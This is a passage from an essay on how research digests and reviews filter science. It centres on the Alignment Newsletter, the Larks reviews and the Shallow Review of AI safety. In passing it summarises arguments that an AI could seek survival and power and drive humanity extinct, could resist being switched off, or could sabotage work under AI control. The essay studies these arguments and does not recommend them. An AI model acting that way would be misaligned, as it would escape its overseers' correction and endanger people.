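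These gaps don't prove prejudice, since large teams and well-known authors may write better papers. Like digest editors, in-house editors at a general journal go quickly through far more work than they could study properly, most of it outside their own specialty. A study by Ruishi Chen and others at an elite life sciences journal found that editors were more likely to send papers by higher-status authors out for review, even though they tried to counteract such biases. Papers were also more likely to go out for review when the editors' discussion focused on novelty and accuracy. Novelty thus seems to help a paper when an editor recognises it, but we can't tell from records of these discussions how often editors miss it.

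### After a leading scientist dies

Perhaps the strongest evidence that eminent people affect what others work on comes from their deaths. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still doing research. They used software to divide the scientists' work into 3,076 narrow subfields, each made up of papers on nearly the same topic as one of a scientist's own papers. They then compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

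After a star scientist died, the star's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected. Everyone else published 8.6% more, and after five years this increase made up for the co-authors' decline. Most of the extra papers came from people who had hardly worked in the subfield before, not from the star's established rivals. These papers addressed the subfield's central questions but drew on ideas from elsewhere. The rise was entirely in papers that cited nothing from within the subfield.

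The number of these papers that reached the top 1% for citations rose by 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't increase. Some of that success may be due to the star's absence, since later authors who would have cited the star's next paper had to cite somebody else. The newcomers didn't publish more in total but moved their effort from other subfields, which presumably lost some research.

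Azoulay and colleagues found almost no evidence that the stars had used power over journals and grants to keep outsiders away. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH grant panel and only three had edited a journal. Leaving these people out hardly changed the results.

The stars' co-authors had somewhat more control. In the subfields of the more eminent stars, outsiders' output rose by 14% where few or none of the star's co-authors had served on grant panels, and fell by about 8% where more had. The fall could be due to chance, and the latter subfields were only 9% of the total, so panels can't explain much of the overall pattern. Editorial influence made a smaller difference. Outsiders also entered less where the existing researchers worked on very similar problems or mostly wrote papers with each other, but these comparisons are only correlations.

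The remaining explanation is the star's mere presence. Outsiders' output rose by 13% after the death of a more highly cited star and by 4%, which could be due to chance, after the death of a less cited one. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. But they can't observe anyone deciding to stay away, and some outsiders may have reasonably expected the star to solve the interesting problems first.

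The study takes its title from Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Planck probably meant scientific revolutions, and Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier research gave little support to the idea that older scientists are slower to accept them. The new papers in their own study mostly added to existing work rather than overturning it.

### What an editor without a veto can still do

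A digest editor can't reject a paper the way a referee can, or exclude a whole type of paper, as Goudsmit reportedly did at *Physical Review*. The paper is usually public already, and its authors can promote it in other ways. Fourteen papers became the most cited in their group even after a leading medical journal rejected them, so an unfavourable line in a newsletter is unlikely to keep a strong paper from being widely cited.

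The uneven scrutiny that Mahoney found probably carries over to digests, because it concerns how people read and not what powers they have. It may be worse in one respect, since nobody checks a single editor's verdict before it goes out, whereas a journal usually asks two or three referees and its editor can overrule one who seems prejudiced. But a digest's verdict is public and signed, while Mahoney's hostile referees wrote privately to an editor. Researchers whose paper a digest treats unfairly can say so in front of the same readers.

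Referees also have to respond to whatever the journal sends them, whereas a digest editor can stop after the abstract without anyone learning that the editor saw the paper. None of these experiments measures that kind of neglect. They also provide little evidence about failure to understand, since Mahoney's referees knew what the unwelcome results meant for their school. One could adapt his method by asking editors to summarise papers from several schools and then asking members of each school whether they accept the summary.

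A digest editor might discourage people from entering a subject, as the stars seem to have done, but this is harder to establish. Like an editor, the stars had no veto in most cases. Li told Love that researchers who expect bias against their field may put less effort into good research, and someone who expects a digest to ignore or dismiss their approach might do the same. But the stars had published 138 papers on average and won about $17 million in grants, and the most eminent of them had the clearest effects. An editor known for reading other people's work would probably deter fewer people, except in a field so small that newcomers have almost no other way to get noticed.

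Some deterrence may even be useful. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that gatekeeping can help a young field, because researchers who share assumptions and methods can build on one another's results. Removing the gatekeeper also wouldn't give every idea an equal chance. Desmond (2024), in *Gatekeeping should be conserved in the open science era*, argues that scientists with too much to read will always need some way of ranking it, so another filter will take the gatekeeper's place. If readers then rely on authors' reputations, an unknown researcher with an unfamiliar idea may be worse off than under a prejudiced editor who at least looked at the paper.

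## The Alignment Newsletter, 2018 to 2022

AI alignment is the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Many of its researchers fear that a very capable system with the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe, though they disagree about how likely this is and what would prevent it. From April 2018 to July 2022, Rohin Shah summarised and judged their work in the Alignment Newsletter, a mostly weekly email. He admitted in 2019 that he left out some good work because he found it hard to understand, and in 2021 that he chose articles partly because they agreed with his views. Nobody has measured whether the newsletter changed anyone's research.

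### From a seminar to a spreadsheet

When the newsletter began, Shah was a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), he recalls that someone at a CHAI seminar suggested taking turns collecting new papers for the group. Shah already did this for his own notes, so he volunteered to do it alone. By the fourth internal issue, he had found more links than he could summarise. After just under two months, he made the newsletter public.

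A typical entry had a summary, meant to contain only things the authors would agree with, and a separate opinion from Shah. He thought the opinions were probably the key feature, because authors believe in their own ideas and many papers aim to impress. Every entry also went into a public spreadsheet, which Shah wanted people to see as the main product, with the weekly email as a list of changes to it. Someone who came across an unfamiliar paper could search for it there and see what he thought of it.

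By 2019 each issue took 15 to 20 hours. Two to five of those came from Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, who had started contributing summaries the previous autumn. Shah spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter in its first year, and estimated that he would have spent about half of that time reading and summarising papers anyway.

Rohin Shah found papers through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a site for finding preprints, so he depended on other curators and recommendation software. By April 2019, Twitter was showing him more attention-grabbing posts and less research, and Arxiv Sanity had almost stopped working for him. He could therefore leave out a paper because he had never seen it.

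### More subscribers than researchers

The newsletter had 889 subscribers in April 2019. Shah estimated that AI safety researchers, including those working on strategy and policy, would account for only 100 to 200 of these even if most of them had signed up. At least three-quarters of subscribers were therefore outside the field.

Shah picked 25 subscribers at random and looked them up. Four were in the existential-risk community, and two were AI researchers sympathetic to it. Six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in the subject, and he could not easily find another five. The rest were students, people at AI start-ups and interested outsiders. Because he wrote for specialists and left much of their jargon unexplained, he was surprised that so many others found the newsletter useful. He wondered whether his summaries gave some of them only an illusion of understanding, or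 whether they enjoyed feeling part of an elite. A college student replied that the second explanation "might be me at this point", but added that looking up unfamiliar terms was a good way to learn.

Other curators helped the newsletter grow. In July 2018, for example, it gained 112 subscribers in one week after the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage tweeted about his favourite newsletters. It had 2,443 subscribers by April 2021 and more than 2,600 in May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page for the latter figure. The table compares the two years for which Shah published details. The numbers of people are approximate.

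| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Share who opened a typical issue | just over 50% | 39% |
| People who opened it | 450 | 950 |
| Share who clicked on a link | 10–15% | 4% |
| People who clicked on a link | 90–130 | 100 |

Twice as many people opened the email in 2021, but about the same number clicked through to any of the original sources. Shah suggested this was because he now covered fewer items and his summaries explained more. He distinguished summaries that advertise a paper, helping people decide whether to read it, from those that explain its main ideas so that people don't have to read it. He had moved towards the second kind. This served busy readers well, but more of them had only Shah's account of a paper to go on, so any misreading of his would do more harm.

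### Good work that Shah found hard

In 2019 Shah wanted the spreadsheet to become a fairly complete database of AI safety research. He wrote that it fell short partly because he often didn't cover good work in agent foundations, which he found hard to understand.

Berzelius thought Laurent's nucleus theory was worthless speculation, whereas Shah believed some of the work he was leaving out was good. Shah also told people about the gap. When one reader asked for a yearly overview, he recommended someone else's annual literature review because it might list agent foundations papers he had not summarised. But someone who only searched the spreadsheet could not tell whether Shah had rejected a missing paper, never seen it or not understood it.

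The gap seems to have narrowed later. The page for Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018) on LessWrong, a discussion site where he also posted it, lists all 173 issues, and from issue 54 nearly every title names a main topic. Three of those 120 titles clearly concern agent foundations: issue 127 on Cartesian frames, a way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment; issue 143 on agents that are part of the world they reason about; and issue 163 on finite factored sets, a mathematical tool for working out what causes what. All three date from about December 2020 or later. This count is only a rough guide, because a few other titles are borderline, such as one on what optimisation means, and titles leave out the shorter entries. Still, Shah evidently learned enough to explain some of this work at length.

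Shah's readers gave him little encouragement to cover difficult theory at length. Issues 127 and 163 drew no comments on LessWrong. In a 2021 survey, readers rated long summaries, which took up a whole issue, lower than any other feature. Shah said he would still write them for some subjects but might cover others, such as the agent foundations theory infra-Bayesianism, more briefly. Difficult theory takes an editor longer to understand and more space to explain, so it is an obvious choice to cut when readers prefer short entries.

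### From confusion to a framework

Shah was new to the field when he started the newsletter. In a second retrospective, in April 2021, he recalled that when he wrote the first, he probably still found everything confusing and his views changed wildly every couple of months. His views settled soon afterwards. In 2021 he still stood by most of what he had said in a conversation in August 2019, but he doubted that his opinions of August 2018 would have lasted even a year. He now had "a relatively firm framework" and was working out the details within it.

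In 2019 Shah worried that there would soon be too much research to summarise. By 2021 there was more research, but he covered fewer articles per issue and wrote more about each. He explained that he had become more opinionated about what alignment researchers need to know, and that he was in effect selecting articles partly by how much they agreed with his understanding of alignment. He added that other researchers would probably choose a very different set, especially of academic papers, and warned that the newsletter had become a worse overview of the field than before.

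However, about a month later he wrote that he was excited about many more subfields than in the early days, when he had concentrated on a few, such as how AI systems can learn what people want. He could no longer keep up with them all, so he relied on quick intuitive judgements. He still tried to cover almost every good new article that was directly about alignment. His framework therefore probably had more influence on which of the thousands of other machine learning papers he considered relevant than on whether readers heard about the field's own debates.

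Having a framework also made Shah more useful in some ways, because an editor who changes his mind every two months can list what is new but can't reliably explain how it fits together. Li found a similar trade-off at the NIH, where reviewers close to an applicant's work were both more biased and better informed.

Other contributors might have balanced Shah's preferences. In August 2019 he asked for help because he could manage only one issue every two weeks, and six people joined. He thought this worked well, and the newsletter became weekly again. But by April 2021 more than half of his nine contributors had stopped writing summaries, and the others were writing few. Shah decided not to look for replacements, because the newsletter was turning into one about his own views.

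He also asked readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. He wrote that doing so would mislead even someone who deferred to him completely, because he often misjudged how important a paper was by his own standards. When he felt lukewarm about a paper, talking to the authors almost always raised his opinion of it. He highlighted articles that most technical alignment researchers would benefit from reading, which weren't necessarily the most important ones. An excellent paper full of practical tips for training AI on human feedback might not qualify, because many of those researchers didn't do that kind of work.

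This was good advice but hard to follow. A newcomer who sees one paper highlighted and another missing will probably conclude that the first is better. Shah's remark about lukewarm papers also suggests that he underrated much of what he left out, because he presumably never had the conversations that would have raised his opinion of most of it. In 2019 he had told a reader that he could decide in about five minutes whether to include something, "with relatively high accuracy". It is hard to see how he could have checked this for the papers he turned down.

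### Could the newsletter mislead a whole field?

Shah wrote in 2019 that the newsletter might cause an information cascade. Nearly everyone in the field read it, he said, so they might all pick up the same belief from it and then become overconfident because everyone else believed it too. Apart from the time the newsletter took, this was the only possible harm he considered important enough to discuss.

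He thought the risk was small. The newsletter contained so much that some readers would forget any particular idea, so only big ideas that he repeated often could spread in this way. The most obvious candidate was his general opposition to the approach to AI safety associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, but that approach was still common among researchers. He also doubted that established researchers would adopt a big idea just because others believed it.

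The first argument works for individual claims but not for omissions, since a paper can go unread without anyone having to remember anything. The second is weak evidence, because the newsletter was only a year old and the approach might have been even more common without it. The experiments that Weizsäcker pooled give the third some support, because participants trusted their own evidence more than they should have. However, Shah told a reader he was mainly worried about researchers who work in a different area from the paper's. They would often have read only his summary, so they would have no evidence of their own to trust.

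The few readers who replied on this point also thought the risk was low. One argued that people are less likely to agree uncritically when the opinions are clearly Shah's and not the authors'. Shah answered that the same is true of journalism, yet people often believe journalists uncritically. The reader added that some agreement is healthy, because if nothing in the newsletter ever won wide acceptance, either the field was failing to settle its questions or Shah was leaving out the ideas that could settle them. The reader suggested having two or more contributors write separate opinions on the same paper to show that informed people disagreed.

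Comments on the newsletter give mixed evidence about whether readers copied the editor's opinions. About half of the 173 issues received no comments on LessWrong, and Shah couldn't tell whether readers agreed with him, didn't care or just used the newsletter to find papers. But readers did respond to issue 80, which he devoted to his most contentious views. It summarised conversations with four researchers, including Shah, who were optimistic that AI safety would be solved "by default". It received 95 comments, nearly five times as many as any other issue. Readers who argue that much are unlikely to be copying the editor's opinion, at least on a subject they already know.

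### Keeping strong criticism private

Shah decided from the beginning not to publish strong criticism of any particular piece of research. When he had a negative impression, he expected that talking to the authors would improve it about 90% of the time, since they know more about why their approach might work than they put in the paper. He also didn't want to alienate people, and he wanted to reduce the risk of cascades by giving space to views he disagreed with rather than attacking what would inevitably be a caricature of them.

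The 90% figure is a better argument for caution than it may seem. If Shah could predict that a conversation would usually raise his opinion, he had reason to raise it beforehand, unless the remaining 10% of conversations lowered it a great deal. Holding back his harshest verdicts partly corrected for a bias he knew he had. But authors are practised at making their work sound promising, so some of the rise in his opinion may have come from persuasion.

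Shah acknowledged two drawbacks to not saying everything he believed in the newsletter. He was more likely to give a wrong impression by accident, and he was withholding some disagreement, which is one of the main ways a field makes progress. He thought the second drawback was acceptable because he could argue elsewhere, in forum posts, emails and conversations. His strong critiques also went into a private edition for CHAI.

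A small group at Berkeley therefore saw verdicts that other subscribers did not. Those other subscribers included many of the researchers whose work Shah was judging, who could hardly correct criticism they never saw. One reader approved of the policy for a newsletter but said it made them feel less need to write in with corrections, so it may help explain the lack of comments. The policy also made omissions harder to interpret, since an editor who never says that a paper is bad may leave it out for that reason.

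Shah's rule for summaries had a similar drawback. He usually left out statements he thought were wrong, unless they were central to the article. This kept him from spreading minor errors, but a claim that seems minor and wrong to an outsider can be part of why the authors hold their main view. They might accept every sentence of a summary that omitted it and still feel that the summary made their position look less well supported than it was.

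### Summarising Yudkowsky

One summary survives in both draft and final form, along with comments on the draft from the people it summarised. In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Ngo, a former contributor to the newsletter, debated the difficulty of alignment on Discord, and they later published the transcripts. Shah drafted a summary and emailed it to both men on 6 November to check that he wasn't misrepresenting them, noting that a conversation is much harder to summarise accurately than a paper. The emails appear in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022).

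In Shah's account, Yudkowsky's argument had four steps:

1. People will keep improving AI until it either destroys the world or enables someone to take a "pivotal act" that stops careless developers from destroying it.
2. Either outcome requires plans with enormous effects. To produce such plans, an AI has to forecast consequences, anticipate obstacles and search for ways around them, which Yudkowsky calls consequentialist reasoning.
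3. Developers select AI systems for impressive results, which will eventually produce this kind of reasoning but does not determine what goals it will serve. Survival and power are useful for most goals, and an AI that pursued them would drive humanity extinct.
4. None of the methods people have suggested seems to prevent this.

Ngo had several replies. For example, less dangerous AI systems might do alignment research for us, or an AI might describe plans without carrying them out.

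Both men answered the same day. The table shows their main objections and the wording in the Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #171* (2022), the audio edition of the issue containing the summary.

| Shah's draft | Objection | Published version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This is Yudkowsky's "main argument" | Yudkowsky had tailored these answers to Ngo's questions and never called them his main argument | "His argument in this dialogue" |
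| We should expect catastrophe unless we find a way to constrain the AI's goals | Yudkowsky doesn't think in these terms and wouldn't rule out other kinds of solution | We should expect catastrophe "by default" |
| Ngo hopes that "narrow" AI could help to save the world | Ngo meant anything short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, including some quite general systems | AI systems "not of world-destroying intelligence and agency" |
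| Narrow AI can't destroy the world, because people won't carry out plans that would | Ngo thinks plenty of people would | Removed |
| Yudkowsky finds it "plausible" but unlikely that narrow AI will do alignment research better than humans | Yudkowsky finds it implausible, because any AI that can do such powerful work is dangerous | AI that helps enough to make a difference is "almost certainly already dangerous" |
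| An AI that only states plans might be a small improvement | Yudkowsky sees no significant improvement if the plans are powerful enough to save the world | Removed |

The fifth correction matters most. Shah wrote in his draft that Yudkowsky doubted limited AI systems would become good enough at alignment research. Yudkowsky actually claimed that any system good enough to help would be too dangerous to use. He compared asking for a safely weak system that can save the world to asking for "nonwet water". A reader of the draft might have thought that rapid progress in limited systems would answer Yudkowsky's objection, but he thought it would bring the danger closer.

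Shah explained that he had taken "plausible" from the debate itself, where Yudkowsky had called the idea one of the "more plausible" miracles that anyone could specify in advance, though Shah conceded that it was still a miracle. His own view of AI progress may also have contributed to the mistake. In the opinion that followed the summary, he wrote that he expected AI to improve gradually, from shallow rules of thumb to the kind of planning that worries Yudkowsky. Someone who expects this would naturally ask how far a limited system will get.

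Two problems remained in the published summary. Shah had asked whether he should also reword the statement that selection does not constrain an AI's goals, since it used the same terms Yudkowsky had just rejected, but the statement stayed in. He had also asked whether the argument was one of many independent reasons for Yudkowsky's overall pessimism or one whose refutation would change his mind. The summary doesn't include an answer, so a reader who found a flaw in the argument would not have known how much it should affect Yudkowsky's conclusion.

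Shah changed only one word of his opinion, replacing "narrow" AI with "non-scary" AI. He agreed that consequentialist reasoning was a major danger but remained more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He thought partial safeguards might hold until AI was capable enough for a pivotal act and the AI's goals might turn out good enough without much effort, and he expected some coordination to avoid the greatest risks. The misreading probably hadn't caused the disagreement, since his reasons stayed the same after he corrected it, but he may have fixed the wording without reconsidering his reply.

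One test of a summary is whether people accept its account of their own position. The draft failed this test in several places, and the revision dealt with nearly every objection, though the emails don't include a final approval from Yudkowsky. Still, sending the draft to both men took Shah very little effort and caught a serious error. He often sent drafts to authors, who were usually happy overall but had some specific complaints.

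Checking with the authors doesn't always solve the problem, because sometimes even a willing opponent cannot reconstruct a view. After the debate, Yudkowsky complained that Ngo wanted successful advance predictions from his theory, as if it were a theory of gravity, when it was closer to a tool like probability theory. Ngo replied that "you have the abstraction in your head, and I don't". Without a full explanation, he could not tell whether the concept was precise enough to yield predictions, and asking for them was his second-best way of finding out. If Ngo still had not grasped the idea after days of discussion, Shah could hardly have conveyed it in a few paragraphs.

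The same issue contains another sign of this difficulty, in Shah's summary of a debate between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about whether AI progress would come in sudden jumps. Shah thought they were mostly talking past each other, so he listed the ideas behind each view separately. He then remarked that the ideas all seemed compatible and that he believed each of them to some degree. A summary that makes opposing views look compatible has probably missed what divides them. Shah saw this and told readers that the two presumably disagreed about something nobody had yet made explicit.

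### How it stopped

The audio edition of issue 171 came out on 23 January 2022, and the next, *Alignment Newsletter #172*, followed on 5 July. In it, Shah apologised for the gap and said he had been very busy and also "a bit tired of writing it". He intended to continue but could not promise a weekly issue. Issue 173, on recent language models from DeepMind, appeared later that month and was the last. Its audio edition, dated 21 July 2022, is still the newest episode on Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* page. He does not seem to have announced that the newsletter was ending.

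In 2019 Shah had promised to give three months' notice if he decided to stop, because he thought it was bad for a project to depend on one person's motivation. Readers had suggested more durable arrangements. One proposed a small publishing organisation with paid staff, and thought that editing the newsletter could become a full-time job. The reader also argued that independence would avoid any suspicion that an employer such as DeepMind was influencing the coverage. Shah saw high fixed costs and little benefit. He said that if he worked on the newsletter full time, it would be about twice as long and people wouldn't read most of it. He later joined DeepMind and said in the newsletter that its views were his own.

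### What readers gained

Readers who responded to Shah were enthusiastic. One wrote in 2019 that without the newsletter they wouldn't know how to find all the new papers and posts. In the 2021 survey, readers rated the newsletter 4.47 out of 5 on average, the regular summaries 4.27, and the opinions, which Shah had considered the key feature, 3.95. They most often said it helped them keep up with the field, especially with work that did not appear on the Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers post. But only 66 people responded, about 7% of those who opened a typical issue, and people who fill in a survey about a newsletter usually like it.

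The newsletter did not need to save each reader much time to be worthwhile. If 150 researchers read every issue, saving each reader six to eight minutes would have made up for the 15 to 20 hours Shah and his contributors spent. If only 30 read it, it would have had to save each reader 30 to 40 minutes, which is still possible for a digest that covers several long papers.

The lower readership figure may be closer to the truth, at least for the final year. In a 2022 survey about learning resources for alignment, the newsletter scored highly for total usefulness, but the ratings imply that at most 6 of the 30 respondents who were paid to do technical alignment research had engaged with it. Even allowing for the small sample, the true share was probably below 40%. By then Shah had published little for months and the field had many new members, so he may still have been right in 2019 that nearly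 everyone read it. But if so few researchers still used it by 2022, it could no longer do much to inform or mislead the field.

Shah never became confident about the newsletter's benefits. In 2019 he thought the most important one was that researchers learned about work outside their subfield, but he considered it entirely possible that this did not happen at all. He was sure only that the newsletter improved his reputation and that of CHAI and the field, which he said would not have been enough to justify the time. He was just as uncertain two years later.

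Shah's spreadsheet might allow a modest test. He planned to keep adding links to papers he didn't summarise, so researchers could compare later citations of the papers he summarised with those of similar papers he only listed. He would have found the papers in both groups, which removes one source of bias, but he chose which to summarise, and that choice could explain much of any difference. Citations would also miss the benefit he cared about most, since a researcher can learn a lot from another subfield without citing it. A better test would have been to ask researchers what they knew about other subfields while the newsletter was running and again after it stopped.

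## Who reads for AI safety research now: yearly reviews, weekly letters and language models

The field's other one-person survey, a yearly review by someone who writes as Larks, ended before Shah's newsletter did. Since 2023 a small team has published a yearly list of who is working on what, and a few people write regular letters about AI that include some safety research. Researchers can also ask language models to find and summarise papers. Each of these does part of what Shah did. The yearly list is the broadest, and researchers can correct their own entries, but the team spends only an hour or two on each entry. A language model could read every paper, but if many people rely on the same one, they may all miss the same things.

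### Reading papers like a stock analyst

Larks published six reviews, beginning with *2016 AI risk literature review and charity comparison* and ending with one covering December 2020 to November 2021. He compared his role to a securities analyst's. He read each organisation's papers for the year, summarised the most relevant in a paragraph each, and weighed its output against its budget to help donors decide where to give. He also divided each organisation's cash and promised grants by its next annual budget, as a rough measure of how urgently it needed money. In 2018 he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody else had attempted this.

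Larks sometimes told readers something a paper had left out. One 2021 paper described a system that learns by imitating a person. The researchers made clear in a blog post that they were worried about mesa-optimisers, AI systems that acquire goals of their own during training. The paper never used the word, perhaps because of its reviewers, and Larks pointed out that the omission made the paper's significance much harder to see.

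Larks had more trouble with an argument by Andrew Critch, a researcher at CHAI, that AI systems could together cause a catastrophe even if each was well aligned, because competition would force companies to sacrifice alignment. Larks wrote that this confused him, since in standard economics fierce competition between firms is good for consumers. He then offered the best version of the argument he could think of, in which the firms exploit insecure property rights, and wondered whether the solution would be carbon taxes. Critch might not have recognised his argument in this form, but readers could tell the summary from the objection because Larks admitted his confusion and gave his reasons.

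Larks was open about his biases. He judged organisations by past output, which favoured older ones, and he slightly preferred to fund groups outside the San Francisco Bay Area. He was not an expert, and found "wordy" papers much easier to evaluate than technical ones, although he thought the technical ones were much more valuable. By 2021 he also had many conflicts of interest, some of which he couldn't disclose, so he told readers to assume he might have one with any organisation in the review.

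Like Shah, Larks mostly kept quiet about bad work, but he wasn't comfortable with this. Several times, he had learned only by chance that people he respected thought work he admired was very bad, and they had persuaded him. He suspected that researchers outside the right social circles were wasting a lot of time on such work.

He also wrote his donation decision in a simple cipher to guard against information cascades, so that readers could reach their own conclusions before decoding his. His last recommendation, in 2021, left the choice to another group of selectors. He gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual researchers, among others. The organisations he contacted had named that fund most often when he asked who else deserved money. Some of them may have hoped for grants from it, though Larks thought this had little influence on their answers.

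There is little evidence that the reviews influenced donations. One reader of the first edition called it "enormously helpful" with a problem they had been debating. Giving Compass, a website for donors, published an extract in which Larks called one organisation's work a "long-shot bet" but its staff "basically irreplaceable". *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* praised him for drawing conclusions about where individuals might give, which its author considered much harder than summarising. None of this shows how much anyone gave, or whether they would have given it elsewhere. Larks wrote in 2021 that the field's growth was making giving harder for individual donors, and that more and more of the best work came from companies such as DeepMind, which donors couldn't fund.

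In the last edition, he also said he was spending more time collecting scattered information and less time analysing it, and he advertised for a research assistant.

### Two hours for each agenda

In November 2023, people connected with the research organisation Arb published *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, which already referred to "the late Larks reviews". They thought researchers lacked common knowledge of what everyone was doing, which projects had ended and which had only changed their names. Their main aim was to fix this rather than to direct donations. They deliberately made the document "unreadably long" so that people would search it.

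Each entry describes an agenda, a line of research that may involve several papers and groups. In the first edition, a typical entry had a one-sentence summary, an explanation of how its supporters thought the work would reduce risk, some names, an estimate of the staff and money involved, recent papers, and links to critiques.

The team has since changed its methods and categories.

| Edition | Time per entry | How work got in | Main categories |
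| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Not stated | The main author had heard of it, and at least one person had worked on it recently | Understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to solve the problem, theory |
| 2024 | About one hour | "Vibes", after searches of arXiv, conferences and the Alignment Forum | As in 2023, plus safety by design and a miscellaneous group |
| 2025 | About two hours | About 700 of more than 2,000 links, from arXiv, the Alignment Forum and Twitter | AI companies, black-box and white-box methods, safety by construction, getting AI to solve the problem, theory, multi-agent work, tests of models |

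*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third edition, covers the year to 30 November 2025. It includes about 75 agendas, not counting the entries for AI companies. At two hours each, covering them would have taken about 150 hours, roughly a fifth of the time Shah spent on his newsletter in its first year. That estimate may not include the time spent collecting and sorting links.

Two hours is very little for the larger agendas. The entry on attacking current models to see how they fail lists 57 outputs, so each got about two minutes if the entry took the usual time. The team members call their review shallow and say they are specialists in almost none of the subjects. More than thirty people who know the field better gave them comments or suggested sources.

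The review leaves out policy, strategy, the misuse of AI and anything that isn't public. The team tries to include early work that is hard to explain, but admits that it mostly fails and captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems people can already write papers about. This gap may matter more than the announced exclusions, because readers can find policy research elsewhere but can't look up an idea that nobody has written down clearly.

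The review covers unusual theory better than conferences do, because it includes blog posts. The conference count described earlier included 27 agent foundations papers over eight years, while the review's 2025 edition lists 10 outputs under that heading for one year and more under related headings, such as attempts to explain how minds form concepts.

### Corrections in the comments

The team invites people to point out mistakes and promises to fix them. In 2023 it warned that the review probably still contained more than ten inaccurate claims.

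Many researchers took up the offer. In the comments on the 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, one researcher wrote that a grant listed under their name did not exist. The team had relied on a funder's website, which had apparently published the information too early. A week or so later, the researcher reported that the grant was coming after all. Another reader thought the review had overlooked what is now called AI control, which means getting useful work out of AI systems that may be trying to sabotage that work. The team added an entry, and two years later the entry on control listed 22 outputs.

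Readers also corrected the team's understanding of ideas. The 2023 edition used "prosaic alignment" for methods that adjust a model by rating its outputs. A reader objected that Paul Christiano, who coined the term, had meant methods for aligning prosaic AI, which is AI built with roughly today's techniques. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* calls the entry "iterative alignment" and explains in a note what Christiano meant. The correction thus appeared in the review itself, whereas Laurent's supporters had to wait for a rival handbook.

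But this system depends on someone noticing the comment. The 2024 edition listed a text by the researcher Nate Soares as a critique of "guaranteed safe AI", an approach that tries to prove that a system's outputs meet a safety specification. The text was a summary of one such plan, and Soares had said so. The reader who pointed this out had made the same complaint a year earlier, so for a year anyone who looked up the case against the approach could have thought that Soares had criticised it.

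When the team and a researcher disagree, the review sometimes prints both views. In a note in the 2024 edition, for example, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy calls one of the review's statements "very myopic" and explains why. A reader had once suggested a similar practice to Shah. Printing both views takes little space and shows newcomers that the question is open.

### Who chose the categories

Readers can correct an entry more easily than they can change how the review groups its entries. The team warned readers in 2023 that they probably wouldn't like how it had divided the field. One commenter complained of a "LessWrong bias", meaning that the review favoured projects familiar to users of that site. They pointed to 16 university projects on safe learning systems that the US National Science Foundation had funded with $250,000 to $800,000 each. The review's main author replied that only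 one of the people involved seemed to be doing work relevant to artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can). The commenter answered that most of the projects looked potentially relevant, and that not everyone sharply separates the safety of present systems from that of future ones.

Both had a point. A review of this size needs a boundary, and the author had said he wasn't looking for academics who don't describe their work as alignment. But those academics are unlikely to read LessWrong and ask for an entry, so the comment system works worst for the people the review is most likely to miss. From 2024 the team also searched conferences and arXiv, which should help find their work.

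The same commenter had wanted more research on cooperation and governance. The 2025 edition has a new main category for work that starts from many interacting agents. The category's six entries list 62 outputs, although some may appear twice.

The reviews also label agendas by the problems they might help to solve, using a 2023 list by the researcher known as davidad. The website of *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* describes these problems as challenges or assumptions in one view of the field, which it calls "orthodox". It links 24 agendas to the problem that human values are hard to specify, and six to the problem that an AI pursuing a goal has reasons to resist being switched off.

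This is useful for people who hold the orthodox view, but it can distort other people's work. In 2024, someone working on collective intelligence, which aims to help groups think and decide better, said their work addressed two of the problems on the list. When asked whether those two described the whole agenda, they said this "cuts off some nuance". They saw their work as improving a messy future in which very good and very bad things happen at once, and thought it was incomplete to describe it as removing the risk of very bad things. A reader who saw only the label, though it was accurate, wouldn't learn why the person was doing the work.

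One reader of the 2023 edition suggested an openly opinionated survey that would describe every agenda from a single viewpoint and show which assumptions each depends on. They argued that the field already has plenty of viewpoints and that people often can't tell whether they disagree or are just using different words. Another commenter had written about three such assessments of other people's agendas, and each took around 100 hours just to state clearly why they disagreed. At that rate, covering 75 agendas would take 7,500 hours, or about four years of full-time work, and some would be abandoned before the survey was finished.

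An easier option is for several people to publish rival maps of the field. A CHAI postdoc published one, *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, and warned that it was probably biased towards the areas they knew best. A reader who compares two maps can at least see which topics appear on only one.

### Import AI

The weekly letters have many more readers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes *Import AI* to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people. According to the undated biography on his website, he has 70,000 readers a week, more than 25 times the number of subscribers the Alignment Newsletter had in 2022.

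*Who I follow*, a LessWrong post recommending sources on AI, notes that Clark picks just a few papers and doesn't try to be comprehensive. In issue 387, Clark told readers that he would rather send a short issue on time than save up material for a fuller one.

Clark's *Import AI 482*, from late 2026, covers three arXiv papers and a start-up, and ends with a science fiction story he wrote. One paper is about speeding up software on Huawei's chips, one tests whether AI systems can do careful laboratory work, and one presents a set of drone images. None of the papers is mainly about alignment, so *Import AI* can't replace a safety digest.

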